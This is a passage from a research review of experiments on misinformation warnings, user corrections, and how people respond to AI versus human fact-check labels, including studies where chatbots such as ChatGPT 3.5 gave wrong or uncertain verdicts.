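In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a small "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" tag. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines scored 0.187 with the tag and 0.220 in a control group that saw no tags. Untagged false headlines shown alongside tagged ones scored 0.229. The decrease for tagged headlines and the increase for untagged ones were both statistically significant but small, perhaps because many people overlooked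 the tag.

The second experiment measured sharing intentions. Its 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content, each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. One group saw a large "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the false headlines. Another group saw those stamps and a large "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the true headlines. The table shows the percentage of headlines that people would consider sharing.

| Headlines | No stamps (control) | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
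|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

Using only "FALSE" stamps raised people's willingness to share unstamped false headlines by 6.4 points. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect (middle rows). In a survey afterwards, 38.3% of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps said they thought the unstamped headlines had passed a fact-check, compared with 16.0% of the group that saw both kinds.

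The warnings still reduced sharing of false headlines overall, from an average of 29.8% to about 21%, because 12 of the 16 false headlines had a stamp. Pennycook and colleagues calculate that warnings would increase the spread of false news overall if fact-checkers labeled less than a third of it. This assumes that the implied truth effect stays the same size when warnings are rare, but the formula suggests that it would shrink. If fact-checkers check only a tenth of items, an item without a warning has a 53% chance of being true, barely more than the original 50%. The researchers acknowledge that the effect may be smaller if people think most headlines go unchecked. In their second experiment, they told participants that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines.

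Celadin and colleagues found the opposite effect. People shared fewer unrated false headlines when other headlines had ratings. This may be because the ratings covered both good and bad outlets, so people had no reason to think an unrated item had passed a check.

An assistant might produce an implied truth effect within a single post. If a user asks it to check a post containing the false claim about the HPV vaccine and a wrong date, and it corrects only the date, the user may conclude that the vaccine claim is accurate. This is an inference from experiments on headlines, but the user has more reason to conclude this than someone scrolling a feed, because the assistant was asked to check the whole post.

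### Corrections by ordinary users

Users can also correct one another in the comments. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) tested such corrections on 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*. Participants saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. In two of the three groups, four of the false posts each had a short comment in which another user said the post was wrong. In one of these two groups, the comment also linked to a news organization's fact-check.

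| Change in willingness to share corrected false posts | Comment only | Comment with link |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −11.2% | −7.4% |
| India | −5.7% | −11.6% |
| United Kingdom | −1.8% | −8.4% |

Only the 11.6% reduction in India was statistically significant. Adding a link made no significant difference in any country. In the United Kingdom, people barely believed the false posts to begin with, so corrections could change little. Participants also rated the accuracy of every post, which may have worked as an accuracy prompt in all three groups and made the corrections seem less effective.

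Altay and colleagues found no sign of an implied truth effect on the posts without corrections. This makes sense because people don't expect other users to check every post. The researchers think corrections might work better when a platform selects them and displays them prominently, as X does with Community Notes.

In experiments in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025, *The Power of the Crowd*) found that user comments disputing true news made people think it less accurate, even when the post displayed a news outlet's logo. They conclude that people treat such comments as warning signals and process them superficially. If so, an AI that mistakenly disputes true news could make people doubt it in the same way.

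A correction can also affect what the corrected person posts next. *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment on 2,000 Twitter users. Those who were corrected by another user for posting false political news went on to share more low-quality, partisan and toxic content. One possible explanation is that the correction made them defensive. People might be less defensive when an AI assistant criticizes an unpublished draft, because the criticism is private.

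### Labels for true content

Most of these experiments test signals that something is wrong, and only a few test signals that it is true. The only explicit label for true content is the "TRUE" stamp, which raised sharing of true headlines by 5.1 points. In the same group, the "FALSE" stamp lowered sharing of false headlines by 16.1 points.

Other results also suggest that positive signals have less effect than negative ones. In Celadin and colleagues' experiment, star ratings did not significantly increase sharing of true headlines, although these came from reliable outlets. They also cite an earlier study in which low ratings affected belief more than high ratings did. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, argue that "trust" feedback can reduce misinformation by rewarding people for posting accurate content. This feedback is a positive signal about accuracy, but it is meant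 to change what people post, so their argument does not establish how readers respond when a false post receives it.

Mistakenly stamping a false headline "TRUE" might raise sharing by more than the 5.1 points measured for true headlines, but the experiment stamped only true ones. Many participants may have believed those already, so the stamp had less doubt to reduce. The implied truth effect gives some indirect evidence that false headlines would gain more, because a missing warning works as a weak endorsement. It raised sharing by 6.4 points for false headlines and 3.6 points for true ones.

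## Experiments comparing AI labels with human labels

In the experiments on warnings and ratings, the verdicts came from people. Readers might take the same verdict more seriously from an AI because they think machines are neutral, or less seriously because they think machines don't understand the news. Researchers test this by keeping the item and the verdict the same and changing only the source named on the label. In most of these experiments, the researchers choose the verdicts themselves and attribute some of them to AI, so the results show how people respond to the idea of an AI fact-checker, regardless of how accurate a real one would be.

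### Early results

NYU Tandon's *Researchers find that red-flagging misinformation could slow the spread of fake news* (2020) describes an early experiment by Yaqub and colleagues. About 1,500 Americans saw 12 headlines, some true, some false and some satirical, and said whether they would share each article with friends on social media. The false and satirical headlines carried a line in red, such as "Computer algorithms using AI dispute the credibility of this news". Other versions attributed the dispute to fact-checking journalists, major news outlets or a majority of Americans.

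The table shows how each label changed the number of non-true headlines that people intended to share.

| Source named on the label | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | −43% | −61% | −40% | −19% |
| News media | −25% | −36% | −29% | −4.5% |
| The public | −22% | −37% | −17% | −6.7% |
| AI | −22% | −40% | −16% | +8.1% |

The fact-checkers' label had about twice the effect of the AI label. Among Democrats, the AI label worked slightly better than labels naming news outlets or the public, but among Republicans it seemed to backfire. Sameer Patil, one of the researchers, said the team had not expected this and suggested that conservatives may trust more traditional ways of flagging false news.

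The backfire among Republicans may not be real. NYU Tandon gives no margin of error for the 8.1%, and Republicans hardly responded to the labels naming news outlets or the public, so the AI label's true effect on them could also have been close to zero. Some of the headlines were satire, and people most often said they wanted to share fake stories because they were funny, which a warning gives them little reason not to do. The experiment also put no labels on true headlines, so it couldn't test what happens when an AI approves a headline or wrongly disputes one.

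In the March 2022 survey in *Journalistic interventions matter*, Americans rated the effectiveness of labels from algorithms at 4.02 out of 7. This was significantly lower than their rating for fact-checkers' labels and not significantly different from their rating for labels from other users. People who relied more on algorithms to find news rated algorithmic labels higher.

### Experiments since ChatGPT

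In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) tested four kinds of warning in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The 2,049 participants, all American users of Facebook or Twitter, each saw eight posts, half of them false. Some saw no warnings. The others saw a warning on every false post, attributed to an AI tool, fact-checkers, other users or the platform. The table shows the effect of each warning on a scale from −1 to +1.

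| Source of the warning | Change in trust in false posts | Change in sharing intention for false posts |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | −0.160 | −0.068 |
| Fact-checkers | −0.127 | −0.072 |
| Other users | −0.117 | −0.045 |
| Platform | −0.108 | −0.070 |

The AI warning reduced trust the most, but its advantage over the other warnings was small and was no longer statistically significant once Horne corrected for the number of comparisons. The AI warning and the fact-checkers' warning had nearly the same effect on sharing. All the effects on sharing were small, partly because participants who saw no warnings were already very reluctant to share the false posts.

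The AI warning had a clearer advantage among people who distrusted news organizations. In this group it lowered trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the fact-checkers' warning. Among people who trusted news organizations, it did no better than the other warnings. Political leaning did not significantly affect how well any of the warnings worked.

*AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), by Isolde Hegemann, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, describes an experiment designed to revisit the 2020 result. Hegemann recruited 1,450 Republicans and showed them a simulated feed of 17 posts in which fictional users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them misleading and five true. A computer randomly assigned each post either no label or a label from fact-checkers, other users or AI. Hegemann counted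 reacting to a post, reposting it or commenting on it as engagement.

The main analysis covered the 1,209 people who engaged with at least one post. They engaged with 57.5% of the misleading posts that had no label, and labels lowered this by an average of 1.8 percentage points. In Hegemann's full report, *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, AI labels lowered engagement by 2.3 points, labels from other users by 2.1 points, and fact-checkers' labels by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. AI labels did better than fact-checkers' labels by 1.3 points, although Hegemann had predicted before the experiment that they would do worse. This difference remained significant when she included all participants and when she weighted the sample to resemble Republicans nationally.

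Even the AI labels reduced engagement by only about 4% from the starting level. Engagement also measures the spread of misinformation less directly than sharing does, because some of the people who commented on a misleading post may have been disagreeing with it. When Hegemann included the people who hadn't engaged with anything, fact-checkers' labels also had a significant effect of 1.5 points. The evidence that AI labels work better than fact-checkers' labels is therefore stronger than the evidence that fact-checkers' labels don't work on Republicans.

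Labels on true posts didn't reduce engagement with them. These Republicans engaged with true posts about 1.5 points more than with misleading ones when posts had no labels, and about 4.4 points more when they did, mostly because they engaged less with the misleading posts. Hegemann pooled the three sources in this analysis, so it doesn't show whether an AI's approval of a true post has any effect of its own.

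University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite political pattern. Guohou Shan, Jason Thatcher and Sunil Wattal ran two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and the United Kingdom, using news from 2020 and 2022. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and gave more weight to the reputation of the news source.

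This result conflicts less with Hegemann's than it seems to. Her experiment included no Democrats, so it could not show which party responds more to AI, and with 370 people it was too small to detect a difference of 1.3 points among conservatives. This result is harder to reconcile with the NYU Tandon experiment, in which Democrats responded much more to fact-checkers than to AI.

The largest set of experiments found little difference between AI and human fact-checks. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, by Chae and Tewksbury, reports three experiments in which 3,978 participants read fact-checks presented as the work of humans or as AI-assisted. In some versions the AI had supposedly written the fact-check, and in others it had only retrieved one written by a human. The fact-checks still helped people tell true from false when they knew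 AI was involved, even if they had no positive attitude toward AI beforehand. These results are about belief, and warnings often change what people believe more than what they share.

### Why AI labels might work better on Republicans now

Hegemann suggests that AI has improved and become part of everyday life since 2020. Someone who uses ChatGPT every week may well take an AI label more seriously than someone who has only heard of "computer algorithms". But her experiment doesn't test this, because she did not compare frequent and infrequent AI users.

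She also suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users. Her experiment doesn't test this either, but other studies partly support it. Chae and Tewksbury found that in some cases Republicans perceived less political bias in a fact-check when they knew AI was involved. The Institute for Public Relations summarizes an experiment in which people judged fact-checks partly by whether they suited their own side. Naming AI or a crowd of users as the source reduced this tendency, but naming human experts, or experts working with AI, did not.

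Perceived bias can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans already distrusted fact-checkers around the time of the NYU Tandon experiment. Hegemann cites a 2019 survey in which 70% of them said that fact-checkers tend to favor one side. Yet in that experiment, the fact-checkers' label worked better on Republicans than any other label. Perceived bias could explain the change only if Republicans had started to see AI as more neutral or become more hostile to fact-checkers. None of these experiments tracked either attitude over time.

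The two experiments differed in more than their dates. The labeled headlines in the 2020 study were a mix of false and satirical news, while all the posts in Hegemann's study defended statements by Trump. A Republican might accept a journalist's correction of an odd news story but see a correction of Trump as an attack, and an AI label might avoid that reaction. The 2020 label also described AI as "computer algorithms", which may have sounded less competent than "multiple fact-checking journalists". Repeating the 2020 study today with the same headlines and labels could separate these explanations.

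### The machine heuristic

The idea that AI is less biased is part of the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are objective and accurate. People use this mental shortcut to decide whether to trust a verdict without examining the evidence. *AI Agency in Fact-Checking* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this positive heuristic from a negative one, the assumption that machines are mechanical and miss nuance.

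Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, showed 291 American adults simulated posts with labels from AI or human fact-checkers. Some labels cited evidence against the post, some pointed to suspicious wording and some gave no reason. Participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* explains that people thought of AI as objective but lacking human judgment, and these two beliefs offset each other.

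This balance could shift with the task. Participants tended to trust AI more for spotting red flags in a post's language, and humans more for piecing together evidence from several sources. Checking the false claim that the HPV vaccine causes infertility requires piecing together evidence. If the same pattern applies to assistants, people may trust an AI verdict on this claim less than they would trust AI to notice that a post reads like a scam. They may be wrong to do so. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, says that, "despite what people think", AI can be much better than humans at sifting evidence from many sources.

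People can think of AI as objective without liking its fact-checks. Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, gave 480 people fact-checks from a human, an AI or the two working together. The AI fact-checks triggered the machine heuristic (the assumption that machines are objective) more strongly than the human ones did, but people rated them lower in quality and had more negative attitudes toward them. The joint fact-checks got higher quality ratings, but in the experiment on political bias, naming experts and AI together did not make people less partisan.

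The machine heuristic may also matter little when people have a stronger reason to accept or reject a post. *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 526 people saw political influencers attack news organizations. Attributing a fact-check to AI did not make it more effective, even among people who strongly believed in the heuristic. Participants' sharing intentions did depend on whether they had the same political identity as the influencer.

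AI may have more of an advantage with people who are suspicious of human motives. Lan and colleagues tested conspiracy theory news on 506 people. Among those most prone to conspiratorial thinking, AI fact-checkers could strengthen intentions to take corrective action, such as warning others about the story, by activating the positive heuristic. This resembles Horne's finding about people who distrust news organizations, and in both cases the AI seems to benefit from not being human.

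That advantage depends on people seeing the AI as independent. *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?* (Chua and Han, 2026) found, in a small sample of 139 people, that whether an AI fact-checker was American or Chinese affected how credible people found the news it flagged. People also associate particular products with politics, and Republicans on X tend to choose Grok over Perplexity for fact-checks. A generic "AI" label avoids these associations, but people using an assistant know which one it is. This may not matter much, since *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) found that chatbots shifted users' trust in headlines even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to the user's.

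An assistant also gives reasons, unlike most of the labels in these experiments. Participants in the Penn State study preferred some explanation to none. Reasons could help users judge whether a verdict is sound, but they could also make a wrong verdict more convincing. Experiments with fixed, correct labels cannot test the second possibility. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) comes closer to testing it by using fact-checks that ChatGPT produced.

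### Positive labels and approving comments

Most of these labels were warnings, so we learn more from them about how AI might discourage sharing than how it might encourage sharing. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* is more useful here because its labels could be positive. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger randomly divided 1,000 people into four groups. Everyone rated the same 21 political headlines from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for how likely they would be to share them. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, which could be "accurate", "somewhat accurate", "unverified" or "inaccurate". Another saw media bias labels from GroundNews, which classifies news by political leaning. A third saw the GroundNews labels reversed, and the control group saw no labels.

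ChatGPT's feedback raised willingness to share more than the other labels did. Despite the paper's title, GroundNews raised perceived accuracy the most, with ChatGPT close behind. ChatGPT had similar effects across the political spectrum, while the GroundNews labels worked better when a headline matched the reader's politics and made conservatives less willing to share. Counts of likes, shares and comments had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or willingness to share.

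The comparison between ChatGPT and GroundNews doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because GroundNews labels describe the political leaning of news coverage, whereas ChatGPT's labels give a verdict on whether a headline is accurate. People may have been more willing to share after seeing "accurate" because accuracy is a more direct reason to share a headline than political leaning, whoever provides the label. Testing whether the AI mattered would have required a group that saw the same verdicts attributed to a human fact-checker.

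The large differences in how people responded to ChatGPT's labels partly reflect the headlines themselves. The researchers randomized the order of the headlines and the engagement counts, but the labels were ChatGPT's own assessments, and the paper doesn't describe assigning them to headlines at random. Even if the labels had no effect, ChatGPT would tend to call the more plausible headlines "accurate", and people would still rate those headlines higher. The preference for sharing headlines from one's own political side was strongest under "somewhat accurate", but the headlines with that label may also have differed in other ways.

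Comparing the same headline with and without its label would avoid this problem. The paper reports that in additional statistical models, accuracy ratings rose when ChatGPT called content credible and fell when it flagged content as inaccurate, but the paper doesn't show these results. The comparison between whole groups is sounder because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, but the average effect still depends on how many of the 21 headlines ChatGPT approved.

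The results also can't show that AI approval increases the spread of misinformation, because the paper sorts headlines by political leaning and not by whether they are true. Higher sharing intentions could mean more sharing of accurate news, which would be a benefit. The experiment gives some reason to think that AI approval makes people more willing to share, but measuring the harm would require putting positive AI labels on headlines known to be false.

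In *From Doubt to Action*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed people health misinformation with an AI comment that either supported or debunked it, and with high or low social endorsement. They measured whether people intended to look for more information, which is reasonable to do before sharing a post but doesn't show whether they would share it.

The effect of the comments depended on how trustworthy people found the AI. When they trusted it and the post had little social endorsement, debunking comments made them think harder about the post, which increased their intention to look for more information. When they didn't trust it, debunking comments had little effect, but comments supporting the misinformation could make them think harder about a post with little social endorsement. The researchers suggest that an untrusted AI's approval may have made people suspicious.

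This suggests that an AI's approval could backfire among people who distrust it, at least when it appears as a comment on someone else's post. People who ask an assistant about their own draft probably trust it more, since they chose to consult it, so they may respond with less suspicion.

### AI as the author

A label saying that AI wrote an item tells people where the text came from but, unlike an AI verdict, not whether anyone has checked it. In a survey experiment on a representative sample of British adults, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labeling content as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and reduced their interest in the policy it described, but did not significantly change their support for the policy. One possible reason is algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust an algorithm's output less than a person's. People may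 therefore trust a text less because AI wrote it, yet still accept an AI's verdict on a text by someone else. Lan and colleagues varied the AI's roles as author and judge separately and found that each affected how people thought about the AI, and that each effect depended partly on the other role. An assistant that polishes a false post may play both roles for different people. Its praise could make the user more willing to publish, while a label disclosing its help could make readers more doubtful. An experiment on authorship labels measures only the readers' response, so a negative result would not rule out an effect of the assistant's praise on the user.

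## Experiments in which the AI is wrong or unsure

In experiments, people's beliefs have mostly moved toward the AI's verdict whether it was right or wrong, but their sharing intentions have moved less.

### Fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, Matthew DeVerna and three colleagues tested fact-checks written by ChatGPT 3.5. They gave it 40 real political headlines, half of them true, and asked about each, "Do you think that this is likely to be true?" Three of the researchers then classified each answer.

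| Headlines | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 (15%) | 13 (65%) | 4 (20%) |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 (10%) | 18 (90%) |

ChatGPT was good at identifying false headlines but rarely confirmed true ones, and it labeled a fifth of the true headlines false. When it was unsure, it often said that the claim was possible but that it had no information about it. Its training data may not have covered the true headlines, which were more recent than the false ones.

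The researchers showed the headlines to 2,159 Americans. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it, so the question about accuracy could not act as an accuracy prompt for people deciding what to share. Each half had a control group that saw only the headlines, a group that saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, a group that could click a button to see the answer, and a group that saw fact-checks written by a person. The table shows how discernment in each of the other groups differed from the control group's, in percentage points.

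| Fact-checks | Belief discernment | Sharing discernment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, always shown | −4.5 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT, behind a button | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Human, always shown | +18.1 | +9.0 |

Only the human fact-checks had statistically significant effects. ChatGPT's answers did not improve discernment on average, even though they were right about nearly all the false headlines.

The human and AI fact-checks cannot be compared fairly. The human fact-checks always gave a definite and correct verdict, and they included whether the publisher was trustworthy, so they worked partly as source ratings. The researchers added the human fact-check group in 2024 at the reviewers' request, a year after testing the others, so they could not randomly assign people to human or AI fact-checks.

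The human fact-checks also had little effect on false headlines. They helped mostly by making people 9.6 points more willing to share true ones. ChatGPT could hardly have matched this, because it confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines.

### Results by verdict

DeVerna and colleagues then compared the control group with the group that always saw ChatGPT's answers, separating the headlines by verdict. They had not predicted these results.

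| Headlines and verdict | Change in belief | Change in sharing intention |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true (3) | not significant | +11.1 points |
| True, unsure (13) | not significant | not significant |
| True, called false (4) | −12.8 points | not significant |
| False, unsure (2) | +9.1 points | +9.8 points |
| False, called false (18) | not significant | not significant |

When ChatGPT confirmed a true headline, sharing rose about as much as it did with human fact-checks. This suggests that ChatGPT's poor average result came more from its verdicts than from distrust of AI. The 12.8-point fall in belief in true headlines is overcorrection, and the 9.8-point rise in sharing of false headlines is amplification.

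These effects were large for individual headlines, but each applied to only a few. The fall in belief affected four of the 20 true headlines and lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. The rise affected two of the 20 false headlines and raised average belief in false headlines by 0.9 points. Together, these account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point fall in belief discernment. An AI that made the same kinds of mistakes more often would reduce discernment further.

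The main reason for caution is that the amplification result comes from only two headlines. Its confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 17.3 points, and something unusual about those headlines, or about what ChatGPT said about them, could have produced the result. ChatGPT also never called a false headline true, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an AI explicitly endorses a false claim.

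The model is long out of date and, unlike current assistants, could not search the web, so the average result is weak evidence about assistants today. The results by verdict are more likely to still apply, because they depend on how people respond to an answer rather than on how often the answer is right.

### People who chose to see the fact-checks

In the group with the button, participants were between 29 and 39 percentage points more likely to share a headline if they had opened its fact-check, whatever the verdict. They were also 29 points more likely to believe a false headline if they had opened a fact-check in which ChatGPT correctly called it false.

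These comparisons don't show that the fact-checks caused more sharing, because participants chose when to click. Suppose half of them share 60% of all headlines and always click, while the other half share 20% and never click. Participants would then share checked headlines 40 percentage points more often than unchecked ones, even if nobody read the fact-checks. Participants may also have clicked when they already believed a headline and wanted confirmation, then ignored the fact-check when it contradicted their belief.

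The group that always saw ChatGPT's answers gives a better estimate of how reading a fact-check affects sharing, because its members did not choose whether to see one. If reading a fact-check raised sharing by 29 points or more, sharing in this group should have risen by a similar amount for every kind of headline, but the largest significant rise was 11 points.

### Wrong verdicts and sharing

*The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) included false stories that an AI called real, which the ChatGPT experiment lacked. The AI was a simple text classifier that correctly labeled 75% of true COVID-19 stories and 75% of false ones. In the first experiment, 538 Mechanical Turk workers each judged whether 10 stories were real, saw how earlier participants had judged them, and judged them again. They then rated how likely they were to share each story, from 0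 to 100%. One group saw the AI's verdict from the start, another saw it only after making a first judgment, and a control group never saw it.

Correct verdicts made people's final judgments more accurate, and wrong ones made them less accurate. Wrong verdicts also made people more likely to abandon a correct first judgment, even when most earlier participants had also judged the story correctly. The effects on sharing, shown in the table in percentage points, were small.

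| Story and AI verdict | Verdict shown first | Verdict shown after own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called real | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| False, called fake | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| True, called fake | −4.4 | −6.4 |
| False, called real | +2.4 | +3.6 |

None of these changes were statistically significant, but all eight were in the direction of the AI's verdict, which would be a coincidence if verdicts had no effect on sharing. The two columns share a control group, so this is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. A second experiment, in which 1,098 people saw the stories with images, also found no significant effect on willingness to share either true or false stories.

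Wrong verdicts from the AI most likely have a small effect on sharing, though these experiments could not measure it precisely. By these estimates, sharing of false stories rose by two to four points when the AI endorsed them, and sharing of true stories fell by four to six points when the AI doubted them.

*Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a later set of experiments that added an expert. Participants judged health headlines after seeing the opinions of earlier participants and of one person with a background in a field such as medicine or nursing. The researchers made up the expert's opinions, half of which were wrong. Some participants also saw an AI verdict.

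| AI accuracy | Expert | Effect on sharing discernment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Self-described | Rose by 0.41 standard deviations |
| 100% | Verified | Rose by 0.32 standard deviations |
| 80% | Self-described | No significant change |
| 55% | Self-described | No significant change |

An AI that was never wrong helped people make better choices about what to share, but GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt, which was right 80% of the time, had no detectable effect on sharing overall. When it mistook true news for fake, people's willingness to share that news fell by 0.27 standard deviations. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that AI doubt can suppress the sharing of true content. Lu and colleagues report no matching rise in sharing when the same model mistook fake news for real.

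The AI also influenced judgments more than the expert did. In the first of these experiments, a correct AI verdict roughly doubled the odds that someone judged a headline correctly, while having an expert who was right instead of wrong raised them by about 30%. The expert's effect rose to about 80% in the second experiment, where the researchers said they had verified the expert's qualifications. Part of the reason may be that people knew little about the headlines. For most headlines in a pilot study, people judging alone were right only 50% to 60% of the time, barely better than guessing. People who know more about a subject should need to follow the AI or the expert less.

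### Wrong verdicts from a newer chatbot

The systems in these experiments were much weaker than current assistants, and mostly gave a short verdict with no chance to ask questions. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let 705 Americans talk to a chatbot that ran on GPT 5.1 and could search the web. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked the chatbot about each one, then rated their trust again. The chatbot had to begin with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". It called at least 80% of true headlines true and at least 85% of false ones false.

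The table shows the average change in trust, in points on the scale, for each of the paper's two studies. In the first, participants used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the chatbot, and in the second they chose one.

| Headline and verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
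| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the chatbot mistakenly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. When the chatbot mistakenly called a false headline true, trust rose less than half as much as it did when the chatbot correctly confirmed a true one. This happened even though people trusted false headlines less to begin with, which left more room for their trust to rise. Perhaps people could partly tell that the claims were implausible, or perhaps the chatbot found weaker evidence for them.

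This suggests that calling a true headline false does more harm, at least to trust, than calling a false headline true. But the headlines that the chatbot wrongly called false may differ in other ways from those it wrongly called true. He and colleagues also had no group that rated the headlines twice without the chatbot, so some of the change could come from participants reconsidering the headline or giving the answer the researchers seemed to want. They did not ask about sharing. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, changes in belief did not reliably lead to changes in sharing, so a one-point fall in trust may lead to a much smaller fall in sharing.

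He and colleagues suggest several reasons why their chatbot helped people when ChatGPT 3.5 had not. Their chatbot could search the web and had instructions for fact-checking, all the headlines were recent, and participants could ask follow-up questions instead of reading a fixed answer. Web search and the fact-checking instructions probably matter a lot, since the newer chatbot confirmed most true headlines. Better accuracy reduces the number of wrong verdicts, but nothing in these results suggests that people are good at ignoring the remaining ones.

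### Uncertain verdicts

In the ChatGPT 3.5 experiment, ChatGPT's unsure answers about two false headlines made people more willing to believe and share them. One explanation resembles the implied truth effect. ChatGPT called most of the false headlines false, so 13 of the 15 it was unsure about were true. Someone who noticed this pattern could reasonably have taken an unsure answer as a sign that a headline was true.

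If this explanation were right, unsure answers should also have increased belief in the 13 true headlines, but they had no significant effect on those. A simpler explanation is that people may have read "It is possible that…" as mild support. This would fit the earlier results for ChatGPT's "somewhat accurate" labels, although neither experiment tested the wording directly.

He and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When their chatbot called a false headline "Unverifiable", trust in it fell in both studies. For true headlines, trust fell in one study and rose slightly in the other. People have some reason to doubt a claim if a chatbot searches the web and still can't verify it, but not if a model has no information on recent events. The label also sounds more negative than "It is possible".

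The wording of an uncertain answer could therefore determine whether it makes people more or less likely to share a claim. If an assistant can't confirm the false claim that the HPV vaccine causes infertility, "I found no evidence for this" would probably discourage the user from posting it more than "This may be true, but I can't be sure" would. None of these experiments compared such wordings for the same claim, though this would be fairly easy to test.

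### When people see the verdict

In the second of their 2022 experiments, Lu and colleagues found that correct AI verdicts significantly improved sharing discernment only when people saw them after judging the post themselves, rather than alongside it. They report no other significant effect on sharing.

The evidence that timing matters is weaker than this suggests. Among people who could see others' judgments, discernment rose by 0.29 standard deviations when the verdict came afterwards and by 0.21 when it came first. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the difference between the two is small and their confidence intervals overlap heavily. Among people who could not see others' judgments, the corresponding increases were 0.16 and 0.18, so showing the verdict later had no advantage.

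Timing had a clearer effect on how people arrived at their beliefs. Those who saw the AI's verdict first were more likely to agree with it in their initial judgment, and more confident that it was right. When people initially disagreed with the AI, those who saw its verdict only afterward were more likely to switch to it than those who had already seen and rejected it. Lu and colleagues suggest that people take a surprising verdict as a sign that the AI has information they lack.

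When the AI agreed with someone's first judgment, however, the person did not become noticeably more confident or more likely to stick with it. If this also holds for assistants, approval may do little to strengthen the belief of a user already convinced that a false post is true. It could have more effect on someone who is undecided, or who believes the claim but hasn't decided whether to post it. The participants judged news stories, not their own writing, so the result may not apply to praise for a draft.

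Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, argue more broadly for judging first. They reanalyzed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to news headlines. When the AI was right and a person initially disagreed with it, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person had been right, the person gave up their correct answer 20% of the time. People were therefore only somewhat more likely to accept good advice than bad.

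Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. In their calculations, this was 4.5 percentage points more accurate on average than giving one person the AI's advice. The method did better because the AI was right 77% of the time and the second person often agreed with it. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than giving one person the advice. Someone who disagrees with an assistant about a post could similarly ask a friend who hasn't seen the assistant's answer, but this would help least with false claims that fool both the AI and most people.

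### General skepticism

An AI that expresses doubt about some posts could also make people less trusting of posts it never commented on. The best evidence on this comes from interventions that didn't use AI. Hoes and colleagues showed people Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, then asked them to rate the accuracy of several true and false claims. They tested two versions of each intervention against a control group.

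In the United States, fact-checks that named the source of a false claim improved discernment, lowering belief in false claims by 0.35 points on the rating scale and belief in true ones by 0.11. Tips on spotting biased news did not improve discernment. They lowered belief in true claims by 0.10 without significantly reducing belief in false ones.

In Poland, none of the interventions improved discernment, and news coverage worsened it when the coverage gave no context about how common misinformation is. In Hong Kong, where the participants were younger, none of the interventions had a significant effect. Several common interventions therefore seem to cause a little overcorrection, but it isn't inevitable.

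These effects may not last. When the researchers surveyed the American participants again a week later, their belief in both false and true claims was no longer reduced. Consulting an assistant every day might renew people's skepticism before it fades, but the experiment can't show whether it does because participants saw the interventions only once.

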